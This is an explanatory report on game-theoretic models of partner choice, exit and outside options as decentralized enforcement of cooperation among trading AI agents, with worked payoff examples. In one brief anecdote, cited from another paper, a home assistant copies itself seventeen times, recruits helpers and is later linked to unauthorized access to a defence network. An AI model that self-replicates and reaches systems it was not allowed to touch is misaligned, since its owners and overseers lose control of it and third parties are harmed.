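# Partner choice and exit as decentralized enforcement among AI agents

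## What does it mean to enforce cooperation by choosing and leaving partners?

Partner choice means deciding whom to deal with, including turning a partner down or leaving one. Where agents have this freedom, a cheater loses the future business of whoever it cheated, and perhaps of others who hear about it, even if no court or platform operator punishes it. Economists and biologists have studied this mechanism for decades in firms, people and animals. It now matters for AI agents (programs that pursue a task for a person or company with little step-by-step instruction) because they have begun to hire and pay one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy of agents emerging at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee.

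### A purchase of data

Suppose a research agent needs last quarter's shipping prices and finds another agent that offers them for a small fee. It pays, and a file arrives. The file may hold the prices, or it may hold numbers that the seller made up, and the buyer cannot tell which until it has tried to use them. By then the money is gone. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, note that under x402, a protocol with which software pays for a web resource as it requests it, nobody can reverse the standard fixed-price payment, and no hold on the money lapses if the seller fails to deliver. (Their company, XDC AI, is developing an escrow layer for such payments, so they have an interest in the gap, but the gap is real.)

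Only the seller gets a chance to cheat here, since the buyer pays first. Most of the research uses a game in which both sides get the chance, and a small change to the story produces it. Let two agents swap data. Each holds records that the other needs, each must spend effort on cleaning and checking its records before it sends them, and neither can inspect what it will receive before it has sent its own. Good records cost the sender c and give the receiver b, with b greater than c. Junk costs nothing and gives nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma: sending good records is cooperation, sending junk is defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, the numbers in every worked example from here on, an agent's own payoffs are these:

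| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting saves an agent c whatever its partner does. The agent earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two self-interested agents who meet once will therefore both send junk and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single encounter, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither agent gains by changing its own move alone. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent language models mostly defect in this game too.

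Papers differ in how they write the payoffs. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) adds c to every entry, which turns 2, −1, 3 and 0 into 3, 0, 4 and 1. This doesn't change which move is better, but if agents can leave, the payoff for being alone must also rise by c. Otherwise, staying with a defector looks better than it is.

### Two agents who cannot separate

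Now suppose the same two agents swap repeatedly and cannot leave each other. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. With δ = 0.9, they play ten rounds on average. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c now, the same again with probability δ, again with probability δ², and so on:

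(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

An agent that cheats earns b once and 0 ever after. Cooperation holds if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

In the running example, the threshold is 1/3. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2/0.1 = 20 and cheating is worth 3. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth only 2.5, so cheating is better. Delaying the cheating doesn't help, because an agent that plans to cheat in round five faces the same comparison then. The threat is also credible, because once both agents defect, an agent that went back to cooperating alone would get −1 instead of 0.

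The condition shows that cooperation between self-interested agents *can* last, not that it will, since two agents who begin by sending junk never have a reason to stop. It also assumes that each agent learns at the end of a round what it received, which is optimistic for data. If the victim needs k rounds to notice, the cheater collects b in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ c/b. With δ = 0.9, cheating is still deterred if the victim takes ten rounds to notice, but not if it takes eleven.

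The standard repeated game assumes that the two agents have no alternative to playing with each other. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, call models of this type "partner control models without outside options" and say that biologists analysed cheating almost entirely with such models until the early 1990s. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, object that the standard repeated game is an unrealistic picture of social life because it forces the players to take part.

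### Controlling a partner, or choosing another

Partner control means changing a partner's behaviour inside the relationship, for example by answering defection with defection or paying a bonus for good work. Partner choice means deciding whom to interact with. Exit is the part of partner choice that ends an interaction with a current partner. An agent's outside option is what it can expect after it or its partner exits, which may be a new partner or working alone. Hammerstein and Noë give the example of a shopper who turns down a farmer's cherries because a better deal is available elsewhere or because picking cherries oneself takes little effort.

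Partner control and partner choice overlap somewhat. Hammerstein and Noë point out that a partner who fears desertion may behave better, so switching can have some of the same effect as retaliation. This report classifies a response by what the agent does, so leaving counts as partner choice even if the prospect of it had already changed the partner's behavior.

People respond to different things when they punish a partner than when they decide whether to leave. In *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), one person in each pair divided $4 by choosing one of two dice and rolling it. One die kept all the money for the roller two times in three, and the other split it evenly two times in three, so a roller could choose the fair die and still produce a selfish split. In one group, 31 recipients could add to or subtract from the roller's money. Of these, 14 reacted to which die the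 roller chose, and 14 to how the roll came out. Another 31 could only stay with the roller or switch to someone new, and of these, 24 reacted to the choice of die and eight to the outcome. This makes sense if people decide whether to leave by predicting what their partner will do next, since a bad roll of a fair die is little evidence of that.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that hands part of a contract review to an agent advertising exactly the right skill. The hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. Retaliation can't make the hired agent do better, but leaving helps the planning agent as much as it would against a deliberate cheat.

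When an agent simply leaves a partner that cheated, no other agent learns about the cheating, so each new partner has to find out for itself. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches possible partners through ratings, a public record of transactions or gossip. With reputation, one act of cheating can lead agents the cheater has never met to refuse it as a partner.

### Picking, refusing and leaving

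"Partner choice" covers at least three powers that much of the literature does not distinguish. An agent may be able to pick a partner from several candidates or refuse one who approaches it, or it may only be able to leave after dealings have begun.

Picking or refusing a partner well requires some knowledge of the candidate before the first trade, either from earlier dealings or from reputation. Leaving requires only the agent's own experience, but getting that experience can mean taking a loss. In the running example, a cooperator that receives junk from a newcomer loses 1 before it can respond. An agent can leave without anyone else's consent, whereas picking works only if the other side does not refuse.

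Studies give agents different powers over partnerships, so a result from one set-up may not apply to another. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated agents choose and refuse partners according to the payoffs they expect from them. In the experiment in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, people could leave a partner but not choose the next one. After two rounds together, they could ask for a new partner, about whom they knew nothing, and they could keep the old one only if that partner also wanted to stay. In some models, agents make no decisions about partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* studies fixed rules that keep or split a pair according to what both agents just did. Under one such rule, Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated.

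### What "decentralized" means

Enforcement is decentralized here when no authority detects or punishes cheating. Each agent acts on its own information and for its own ends, and any discipline comes from their combined decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations agree on common rules, and "open environments" in which agents meet unknown counterparties without a central body governing them. Partner choice can operate in all three, but in open environments an agent may have little else to rely on.

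Agents in an open environment may still share infrastructure, such as a register of identities or a payment protocol like x402. Whether enforcement is decentralized depends on whether a third party rules on who cheated. A register that only stores ratings leaves that judgement to each reader, while a marketplace that suspends sellers makes it for them. The escrow design of Mohammadkhani and colleagues falls in between, because an operator decides when the seller has delivered and releases the buyer's money, but punishes no one.

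"Enforcement" is a slightly odd word for this, since an agent that leaves may not intend to enforce anything. For example, yucca plants drop flowers that hold too many moth eggs. The moths pollinate the flowers they lay eggs in, but a moth would gain by laying more eggs than suits the plant. Hammerstein and Noë think it likely that the plants originally dropped these flowers to avoid spending resources on damaged ones, and that the limit on egg-laying came as a by-product. Much of exit's appeal as a deterrent is that it can arise from self-interest in this way. Punishing a bad partner usually leaves the punisher worse off, which raises the question of why anyone would do it. Leaving is often the best thing for an agent to do, provided its outside option is better than staying.

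### From firms and fish to software

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a related distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's quality falls or an organization declines, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain and press for improvement (voice). Exit means much the same here. Voice overlaps with partner control but works through communication, whereas an agent can exercise partner control without complaining, for example by answering junk data with junk data.

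Biologists came to partner choice by a different route, starting in the early 1990s. Hammerstein and Noë find it puzzling that the study of cooperation didn't include partner choice from the start, and they attribute the omission to historical accident. They judge that the evidence for cooperation in nature through repeated games alone is weak after almost half a century of work, and that the evidence for partner choice is growing steadily. They are not neutral, since they helped found the approach, but they present partner choice as an extension of partner control, not a replacement for it.

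Other researchers saw early on that freedom to leave also helps cheaters. The review *Game theory in biology* notes that partner switching can make cheating more effective, because a cheater can exploit a series of partners in quick succession. Ashlock and colleagues link this danger to population size. Defectors in a large population may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner, while those in a small one risk isolation.

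A company may need weeks to find and vet a new supplier, while an AI agent can query a register and open a new connection in seconds. This lets the victim of a cheat leave easily, but it also lets the cheat move on to new partners just as easily.

An agent that can search easily may still find few partners worth choosing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain they studied most closely. The main catalogue listed 25,163 offers, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned as much as $10. When the researchers probed the 910 advertised hosts, 474 still answered with a live request for payment. About 85% of the 137 million payments ran from an account to itself or between accounts in one linked cluster. Of the $44 million that changed hands, the researchers could trace only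 about $188,000 to a service named in the catalogue, though up to $20 million may have been genuine. An agent that relies on this market for replacement partners has far fewer to choose from than the catalogue suggests.

Copying makes it harder to enforce cooperation by leaving, because an agent has to know who its partner is in order to leave it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. In their opening story, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and the copies bring in helpers built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI calls about unauthorized access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the helpers no longer exist. A client cheated by one copy should probably avoid the others too if they run on the same model with the same instructions,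 since one copy's conduct is then good evidence about the rest, but it can only avoid the copies it can recognize.

The same difficulty weakens the law, which in human trade backs most of the deals that reputation alone couldn't support. Arbel and colleagues argue that a sanction deters an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that did the wrong, so courts need a way to tell agents apart and to trace each one to a responsible human. Reid and colleagues argue that dismissal and liability do not deter agents because their identities are transient, and that without a system of identities an agent can defect and return as a different agent at its next interaction. A court may still be able to reach the person or firm that owns the agent, if anyone can find the owner. Where nobody can, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) argue in *Tempting the Agent*, the loss of reputation may be the main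 penalty for misconduct. They expect an agent to weigh the future business its good name brings against what it can take today, taking into account how hard it would be to start again.

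## When does the threat of being left deter cheating?

Take the two agents that swap data, and let either of them leave after any round. They have exchanged good records for a while, and one of them now considers sending junk. That would save it c, and its partner would then leave. With probability δ the cheater plays another round, but no longer with this partner. Let S be what it can expect from that round onward if the partnership survives, and N what it can expect if it has to start again. Cooperating is worth b − c + δS and cheating is worth b + δN, so cooperation holds only if

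δ(S − N) ≥ c.

If the two agents cannot separate, N is the value of mutual defection forever, which is 0. In the running example S is 20, so the left side is 18 against a gain of 1. If they can separate, N is the value of the cheater's outside option. When that option is a new partner who is ready to cooperate at once, N equals S and the left side is zero for any δ, so patience doesn't help. The threat of leaving therefore deters cheating only if the cheater would be worse off having to replace the partner.

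Retaliation can't make up the difference. Ghosh and Ray (2023) point out in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that no punishment inside a partnership can leave a cheater worse off than a new partnership would, because the cheater can leave. If a victim answers junk with junk forever, a partner that can't leave gets 0, but one that can will start again elsewhere and get 20.

### Defect-and-run

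A defect-and-run agent cheats each new partner once, then leaves for another. If all other agents cooperate with every newcomer, it earns 3 per round, or 30 over ten rounds, while honest agents earn 20.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) generalizes this result. In its model, a very large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Either partner can end the pair after any round, and agents without a partner are matched at random with a new one who knows nothing of their past. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists in which everyone cooperates in the first round of every partnership. If everyone did, an agent that defected and left after the first round of each partnership would get the highest payoff in the game every round, while the others could average at most the payoff from mutual cooperation, as Graser, Fujiwara-Greve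 and colleagues (2024) explain in *Repeated games with partner choice*. So once agents can leave, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, is no longer an equilibrium, and neither is cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting ever after, which sustained cooperation between two agents who could not separate.

At the other extreme, a population in which everyone defects and runs *is* an equilibrium, since no partnership lasts long enough to reward anything else. But it is fragile. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider a few entrants who also defect in the first round, but stay if their partner defected too and cooperate from the second round on. These entrants lose nothing against a defect-and-run agent and do better than everyone else when they meet each other, so a small group of them can establish itself.

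All of this assumes that news of cheating doesn't travel and that the population is large. In a small population, cheating may eventually hurt the cheater even without records, because its victims start to cheat others and the cheating spreads until it reaches the original cheater. Ghosh and Ray credit Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) with working out this contagion, but think it is unlikely to deter cheating among large numbers of strangers.

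### A slow start

The successful entrants suggest a fix. Suppose both agents in every new partnership defect for T rounds and then cooperate, and either agent leaves if the other departs from this schedule. Economists call the opening rounds a trust-building phase, although the agents learn nothing about each other during them. Instead, the rounds make each agent accept low payoffs before it can cooperate with a new partner.

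Mutual defection pays 0, so a cheater who starts again gets nothing for T rounds and then the same stream of payoffs as before. With S = (b − c)/(1 − δ), this makes N = δᵀS. Substituting gives

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) ≥ c.

The left side is the value of the T rounds of cooperation that a cheater misses. In the running example, with δ = 0.9, one round is enough, because the missed round is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and cheating gains only 1. With T = 1, a new partnership is worth 18. Cheating an established partner therefore yields 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, while staying honest yields 20.

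If b is only 1.5, the agents gain less from each swap and have less to lose. One round of trust-building gives 0.45 on the left side, two give 0.86 and three give 1.22, so three are necessary. A partnership that would have been worth 5 from its first day is then worth 3.65, and about 27% of its value is gone. The cost rises quickly as the benefit shrinks (c = 1 and δ = 0.9 throughout):

| Benefit b | Rounds of trust-building needed | Share of a partnership's value lost |
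|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 27% |
| 1.25 | 6 | 47% |
| 1.11 or less | no number is enough | – |

Honest agents bear this loss even though nobody cheats. It is the price of keeping N below S.

As T grows without limit, the sum δ + δ² + … approaches δ/(1 − δ) and the condition approaches δb ≥ c, which gives the last row of the table. This is also the condition for two agents who cannot separate, because a cheater who faces an endless trust-building phase faces mutual defection forever, the harshest start-up phase possible. For b = 3, partners who cannot leave need δ of at least 1/3, while those who can need 0.37 with two rounds of trust-building and 0.5 with one. So to reach the same cooperation, agents who can leave must be more patient than those who cannot, or lose more rounds to trust-building.

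So far pairs have separated only by choice. Graser and colleagues also let chance break up pairs, and their δ is the probability that a pair avoids this. The condition and the share of value lost stay the same. In the model of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, δ is the probability that a single agent survives the round. A pair lasts only if both agents survive, so δ² replaces δ. With b = 1.5 and individual survival of 0.9, the agents need four rounds of trust-building instead of three, and they lose 57% of the value of cooperation because they must repeat the trust-building whenever a partner drops out.

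*Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* finds that letters from former partners shorten the slow start to a new partnership, even when nobody can verify their contents. Graser and colleagues find in simulations that evolving populations cooperate more when agents can leave than when they can't, even with the losses from starting slowly.

### Waiting for a partner

A delay before the next partnership deters cheating as much as an equally long slow start within it. If a cheater has to spend T rounds alone, earning 0, before it meets someone who cooperates immediately, then N is again δᵀS, so the condition is the same.

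Usually the length of the wait is uncertain. Suppose an agent without a partner finds one with probability α in each round, and new partners cooperate at once. Ghosh and Ray's search model then gives a simple condition for the data swap:

δb(1 − α) ≥ c.

In the running example, a searching agent must fail to find a partner in at least 37% of rounds for the threat of being left to deter cheating. With b = 1.5, this rises to 74%. If α is 1, the condition fails for any b, which is the defect-and-run problem again. A fast search tool for AI agents pushes α towards 1. Speeding up everything equally does not, because deterrence depends on how many profitable rounds a cheater misses, whether a round takes months or milliseconds.

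The best-known model of this kind, from Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), concerns workers whose employers can only sometimes tell whether they are making an effort. Only the worker can cheat, as only the seller could in the purchase of data. If a fired worker could find an equally good job the next day, firing would be no penalty and everyone would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage, so that its workers have something to lose. When all firms do this, none pays more than the others, but labor costs more and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal a penalty, because a fired worker may not find another job right away.

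Without unemployment benefits, workers make an effort if the wage w satisfies

w ≥ e + (e/q)(s/u + r).

Here e is the cost of effort, q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, s is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. Take e = 1, q = 1, s = 0.2 and r = 0.05 per year. To deter shirking, the wage has to be about 3 at 10% unemployment, 5 at 5% and 21 at 1%. At full employment no wage is high enough. The unemployed would work for less than the going wage, but they can't credibly promise not to shirk at the lower wage.

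Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are alike, so a dismissal carries no stigma with the next employer. They concede that moving costs or the loss of job-specific skills can also make dismissal painful, in which case less unemployment is needed to deter shirking. They also find that when a firm hires one more worker, it shortens the unemployment that a shirker at any other firm can expect. This weakens discipline at those other firms, an effect the hiring firm has no reason to consider. A marketplace that helps its agents find partners faster would similarly weaken discipline in partnerships formed elsewhere.

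### Gifts and small first orders

Agents can also be required to give up an amount k at the start of each partnership. A cheater then loses k again with its next partner, which deters cheating if δk ≥ c. In the running example, k has to be at least 1.11. Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) study gifts that serve this purpose. Ghosh and Ray, who mention engagement rings and lavish business dinners, explain that such gifts must be wasteful. If a gift were worth as much to the recipient as it cost the giver, two partners who exchanged gifts would end up where they began, and a cheater would lose nothing by starting again.

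A new partnership is worth 20 − 1.11 = 18.89 with a gift of the right size and 18 with one round of trust-building. Trust-building loses more because a whole round without cooperation destroys 2, while a loss of 1.11 is enough to deter cheating.

Agents that can vary how much they put at stake can avoid this overshoot without gifts. Ghosh and Ray define a norm as a path of cooperation levels that every new pair follows from the start. The path has to serve as its own punishment, because a cheater's penalty is to go back to the beginning of it. They prove that a path with low early stakes can be worth exactly as much as the best arrangement with gifts. In the data swap, suppose that two agents can exchange any fraction of their records, with costs and benefits in proportion. With b = 3, they should exchange four-ninths of them in the first round and everything from then on, which is worth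 18.89. An agent that defects and runs now gets only 1.33 per round. With b = 1.5, the best path has two rounds with no exchange, one at 60% and full exchange afterwards. It loses 22% of the partnership's value, not 27%. (This doesn't contradict the result that someone must defect in the first round, which applies when agents can only cooperate fully or not at all.)

Human lenders do something similar. Aleem (1990), cited by Ghosh and Ray, found that moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan first gave new clients a small "testing loan". Datta (1996) models a credit market in which a borrower can default and move on to another lender, and shows that under the best norm the value of the relationship never falls as it continues. Kranton's *The formation of cooperative relationships* (1996) describes the low payoffs at the start as a "bond". In all of this work, low early stakes make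 starting over with a new partner less attractive. In Watson's models (1999, 2002), by contrast, small stakes mainly reveal what kind of partner one has, and the value of leaving is taken as given.

### When a bad match is the penalty

In the arrangements so far, everyone follows the same rule. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a mixture of rules can also keep agents honest, and can waste less than a single rule. Some agents in their mixture cooperate from the first round. Others defect in the first round and cooperate from the second if their partner also defected in the first. Two agents with the same rule stay together. When an early cooperator meets a late one, the late one cheats and the pair splits up. An agent in a good partnership has a reason to keep it, because its next partner may follow the other rule.

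In their numerical example, the payoff is 55 for mutual cooperation, 60 for cheating a cooperator, −1 for being cheated and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent survives a round with probability 0.95, so a pair continues with probability about 0.90. They find a stable mixture in which about 88% of the agents looking for a partner are early cooperators (solving their equations gives a figure nearer 90%). Every agent then averages about 54.4 per round, compared with 49.6 if everyone waited one round before cooperating.

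An agent that cheats an established partner gains 5 at once but then averages 54.4 a round instead of 55. The partnership would have lasted about nine more rounds on average, so the cheater gives up nearly 6 in later rounds, which is just enough to deter it.

The mixture corrects itself after small disturbances. If early cooperators become more common, late cooperators gain more by exploiting them and increase in number. If early cooperators become slightly less common, they do better and recover. But if their share of the pool falls to around half, they meet too many exploiters and disappear, leaving a population in which everyone waits one round before cooperating.

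This works only where the temptation to cheat is small compared with the gains from cooperation. In the paper's example, cheating adds 5 to a payoff of 55. In the data swap it adds 1 to a payoff of 2, and no such mixture exists, because agents that wait one round earn more than early cooperators whatever the shares. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, b would have to be about 6.7 for a mixture to survive. Agents therefore can't apply the result to every kind of trade, and it is interesting mainly because it shows that some bad partners can make the others more reliable.

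### Why not skip the slow start?

Two new partners would both rather skip the trust-building phase, an objection that Kranton, Ghosh and Ray all take seriously. In the running example with one round of trust-building, the two could agree to cooperate from the first round, which would make their partnership worth 20 to each of them instead of 18. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because everyone else still insists on the slow start. An agent that broke it would get 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, which is less than 20.

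Every other pair can reason in the same way, and if they all skip the phase, a cheater's next partnership is worth 20 from the start. Cheating then yields 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and cooperation collapses. Each pair gains by skipping the phase because its benefit goes to everybody else. Gifts have the same weakness, since two partners can agree to do without them. A wait for the next partner avoids this problem because it happens before the two agents meet, so they can't agree to skip it.

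Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara offer a partial reply. They let newcomers use a new signal to recognize one another, start cooperating sooner with each other, and act like the established agents toward everyone else. This shortens the trust-building phase, but only to the shortest length that still deters cheating. Some trust-building is still needed because they require the newcomers' arrangement to remain stable after it has spread. This requirement is a reasonable test of whether a custom will last, but two agents making a private deal have no reason to apply it.

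Kranton replies that new partners have their own reason for caution if they are unsure how much the other cares about the future. Ghosh and Ray analyze this for a pool in which a fraction π of agents are patient and the rest always cheat. A patient agent doesn't want to risk much on a stranger, so it proposes a small exchange first. It also has to go through some cheaters before it finds another patient agent, which makes that partner worth keeping. Ghosh and Ray prove that if π is below some threshold, the first exchange that suits each pair is also the best one that society could sustain, but above the threshold, no norm can be sustained when pairs can make private agreements.

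For the data swap with adjustable stakes and b = 3, the threshold is about 79%. If between a third and 61% of the agents in the pool are patient, new partners can exchange everything at once, and the risk of meeting a cheat is enough to keep established pairs honest. At 75%, new partners would start with about five-sixths of the records. Above 79%, strangers are so trustworthy that new partners would start with stakes too high for the prospect of starting again to deter cheating.

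Cheats need to make up a fifth of the pool but a much smaller share of the whole population, because they return to the pool after every round while patient pairs stay out of it. If patient pairs last ten rounds on average, the required share of the population is about 3%. Ghosh and Ray take the make-up of the pool as given in their main result, and they only sketch what happens when agents differ in patience by degrees.

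The reply depends on partners being unsure whether the other is patient, and AI agents may sometimes be less unsure than people are. If all the agents in a pool run on the same model with similar instructions, and each of them knows this, a patient agent can infer that its new partner is patient too. Then neither has a private reason to start small, and the objection applies in full.

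## How does the value of the outside option change behaviour?

In the model so far, an agent without a partner earns nothing until it finds a new one. Many agents could earn something alone. The research agent that buys shipping prices, for example, could compile them itself from port records, though slowly and with gaps. Suppose that an agent that leaves its partner, or whose partner leaves, works alone from then on for a fixed payoff of s per round.

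### Two limits

The value of starting again, N, is now s/(1 − δ), while a surviving partnership is still worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Putting both into the condition for cooperation gives

δ(b − c − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ c, which simplifies to s ≤ b − c/δ.

In the running example, the limit is 3 − 1/0.9, or about 1.89, and cooperation yields 2. When s falls in the small gap between these values, both agents do better together than alone, but each does better still by cheating once and then working alone. At s = 1.95, for example, cheating yields 3 + 0.9 × 19.5 = 20.55, while staying honest yields 20.

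The value of s also has a lower limit, because the victim must do better by leaving than by staying. Staying with a partner that keeps sending junk yields 0 at best, so s must be above 0. Otherwise the two stay together and defect, and only retaliation deters cheating, as with two agents that cannot separate.

Between these limits, a better payoff for working alone makes cheating more tempting. The same condition is equivalent to δ ≥ c/(b − s), so in the running example the agents need a continuation probability of at least 1/3 when s is 0, 1/2 when s is 1 and 2/3 when s is 1.5. When s reaches 2, no continuation probability below 1 is high enough.

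Solo work also weakens the penalty for agents that are only waiting for their next partner. If they earn s while they search, the condition from the search model becomes δ(b − s)(1 − α) ≥ c. With s = 1, the threat of being left deters cheating only if a searching agent fails to find a partner in at least 56% of rounds, compared with 37% when s = 0.

### Why a moderate payoff can still help

Khodarinova and Webb find that living alone helps cooperation most when it pays neither too little nor too much, whereas the results above suggest that the lowest payoff is best. Unlike the earlier studies, theirs asks which behaviours spread through a large population when successful ones become more common. Their agents follow one of three rules. Conditional cooperators leave anyone who cheats them, defectors always cheat and never leave, and loners refuse every partner. Once a pair splits up, both agents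 live alone for good.

Their upper limit is the one derived above, which equals 5 − 2/δ with their payoffs, where δ is the chance of surviving to the next round. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated.

The option of living alone helps cooperators because they can use it to escape defectors. Two defectors stay together and get the payoff of mutual defection forever, while a cooperator that meets a defector loses once, then leaves and gets s per round alone. In the running example, a single cooperator among defectors earns −1 + 9s and the defectors earn 0, so the cooperator does better if s is above 0.11. Even one cooperator can therefore get started, whereas in the ordinary repeated game a few cooperators among defectors die out unless there are enough of them to meet one another. In Khodarinova and Webb's model,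 when the payoff from living alone is 2.5 and δ is 0.9, every population that begins with some agents following each rule ends up with only conditional cooperators.

They also find that cooperators and defectors can coexist when s is slightly above the upper limit. If living alone yields 2.5 and δ is only 0.75, their formula gives a stable population of 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. About 77% of agents are then in cooperative pairs and 22% live alone.

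I trust this second result less, if only because it depends on defectors staying with each other for a payoff of 1 per round when each could get 2.5 alone.

Khodarinova and Webb themselves call the rule "rather pathological". An agent that cheated once and then left would do better than both kinds, displace the cooperators and eventually give way to loners. Allowing such agents doesn't change the upper limit, which is already based on a cheat that ends up alone. But cooperation becomes harder to start, because a cooperator can no longer do better than agents that cheat and leave. Loners can still do better than those agents, and cooperators can then establish themselves among the loners.

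### Exit on a network

Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, took their question from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. The economist Justin Yifu Lin had proposed in 1990 that farmers shirked in the new people's communes partly because they could no longer leave. Other economists dispute this, and the paper's model doesn't settle the matter. The model adds a third type of agent, the exiter, which gets a small payoff ε whoever it meets and leaves the other agent with nothing. When two agents cooperate, each gets 1. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are 0.

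If any agent can meet any other and each pair plays only once, exit does not help cooperation. Exiters take over however small the exit payoff ε is, because a small certain payoff is better than being cheated. If the same pairs play repeatedly, or if agents have reputations, exit helps a great deal. Exiters still outdo defectors, who get nothing from each other, and cooperators then outdo exiters if their initial share of the population is above ε. Cooperators need this initial share because they get 0 when a partner exits. In Khodarinova and Webb's model, a refused cooperator also gets the solo payoff, so it loses nothing by trying to cooperate.

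Shen and colleagues then put the agents on a grid, where each plays with four neighbours and tends to copy those that earn more. Exiters dominate once ε exceeds about 0.52, so working alone drives out cooperation when it is worth about half as much as cooperating. In the running example, it has to be worth 94% as much. One likely reason for the difference is that exiters on the grid turn away all their neighbours, whether or not they cheat. This protects the exiters but gives their neighbours no incentive to be honest.

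Below 0.52, the population usually cycles, with defectors replacing cooperators, exiters replacing defectors, and cooperators replacing exiters. Cooperators take over completely only in a narrow band, from about 0.49 to 0.52 when the payoff for cheating is 1.4. The threshold also depends on the network. Where a few agents have very many neighbours, exiters prevail only when ε reaches about 0.91. On a random network where every agent has the same number of neighbours, the cycles can swing so widely that exiters die out and defectors win, even at values of ε that should favour exit. The 0.52 threshold is therefore specific to the grid, and there is no reason to expect it in a market of AI agents.

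### Splitting ten units

The data swap has fixed payoffs, but most partners also have to agree on a price. Suppose two agents can earn 10 a day by running a forecasting service together. The first would earn 2 a day alone, and the second would earn 4.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the split (x, y) that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. If without a deal they would work alone and earn 2 and 4, the product is (x − 2)(y − 4), and the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 6. Each gets its outside option plus half of the 4 units that working together adds.

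In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) object that this treats outside options naively. An option should affect the deal only if the agent would take it, a prediction that did well in their experiment with people. Suppose two agents take turns proposing how to split a deal worth 10, which keeps a fraction d of its value after each failed offer. An agent accepts an offer if it matches what the agent could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. A proposer that keeps x must therefore leave dx to the other, so x = 10/(1 + d). With d = 0.99 the split is 5.03 to 4.97, and it approaches 5 and 5 as delays get shorter. If the second agent threatens to leave for an option worth 4, the first can ignore the threat, because the second would get almost 5 by staying. If the option is worth 6, the first has to hand over 6 and keeps 4.

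| Outside options | Nash solution | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 and 0 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 and 6 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 6 |

Which column applies depends on why the agents are in a hurry to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes impatience from the fear that talks will collapse. If the agents are impatient and leave only when they choose to, an agent's outside option only sets a minimum for its share. If something beyond their control may end the talks and leave both working alone, what they would earn alone always affects the split, which is 4 and 6.

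Both pressures can be present at once. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a formula for this case. If talks are as likely to collapse in any short period as a deal is to lose its value through delay, each agent's starting point is half its outside option. The starting points are then 1 and 2, and the split is 4.5 and 5.5. What agents earn while still bargaining also matters. In a strike, for instance, the starting point is what each side gets during the strike, which may differ a lot from what it would get after leaving for good.

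The outside-option principle also assumes that an agent can leave only after it has refused an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Shaked found many possible outcomes when an agent can leave after the *other* side refuses, since it can then present any offer as final. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, found that this rule favoured the first proposer among people too. Shaked had in mind deals made quickly by telephone. Software agents that send a single take-it-or-leave-it quote are closer to that case than to the one the principle assumes.

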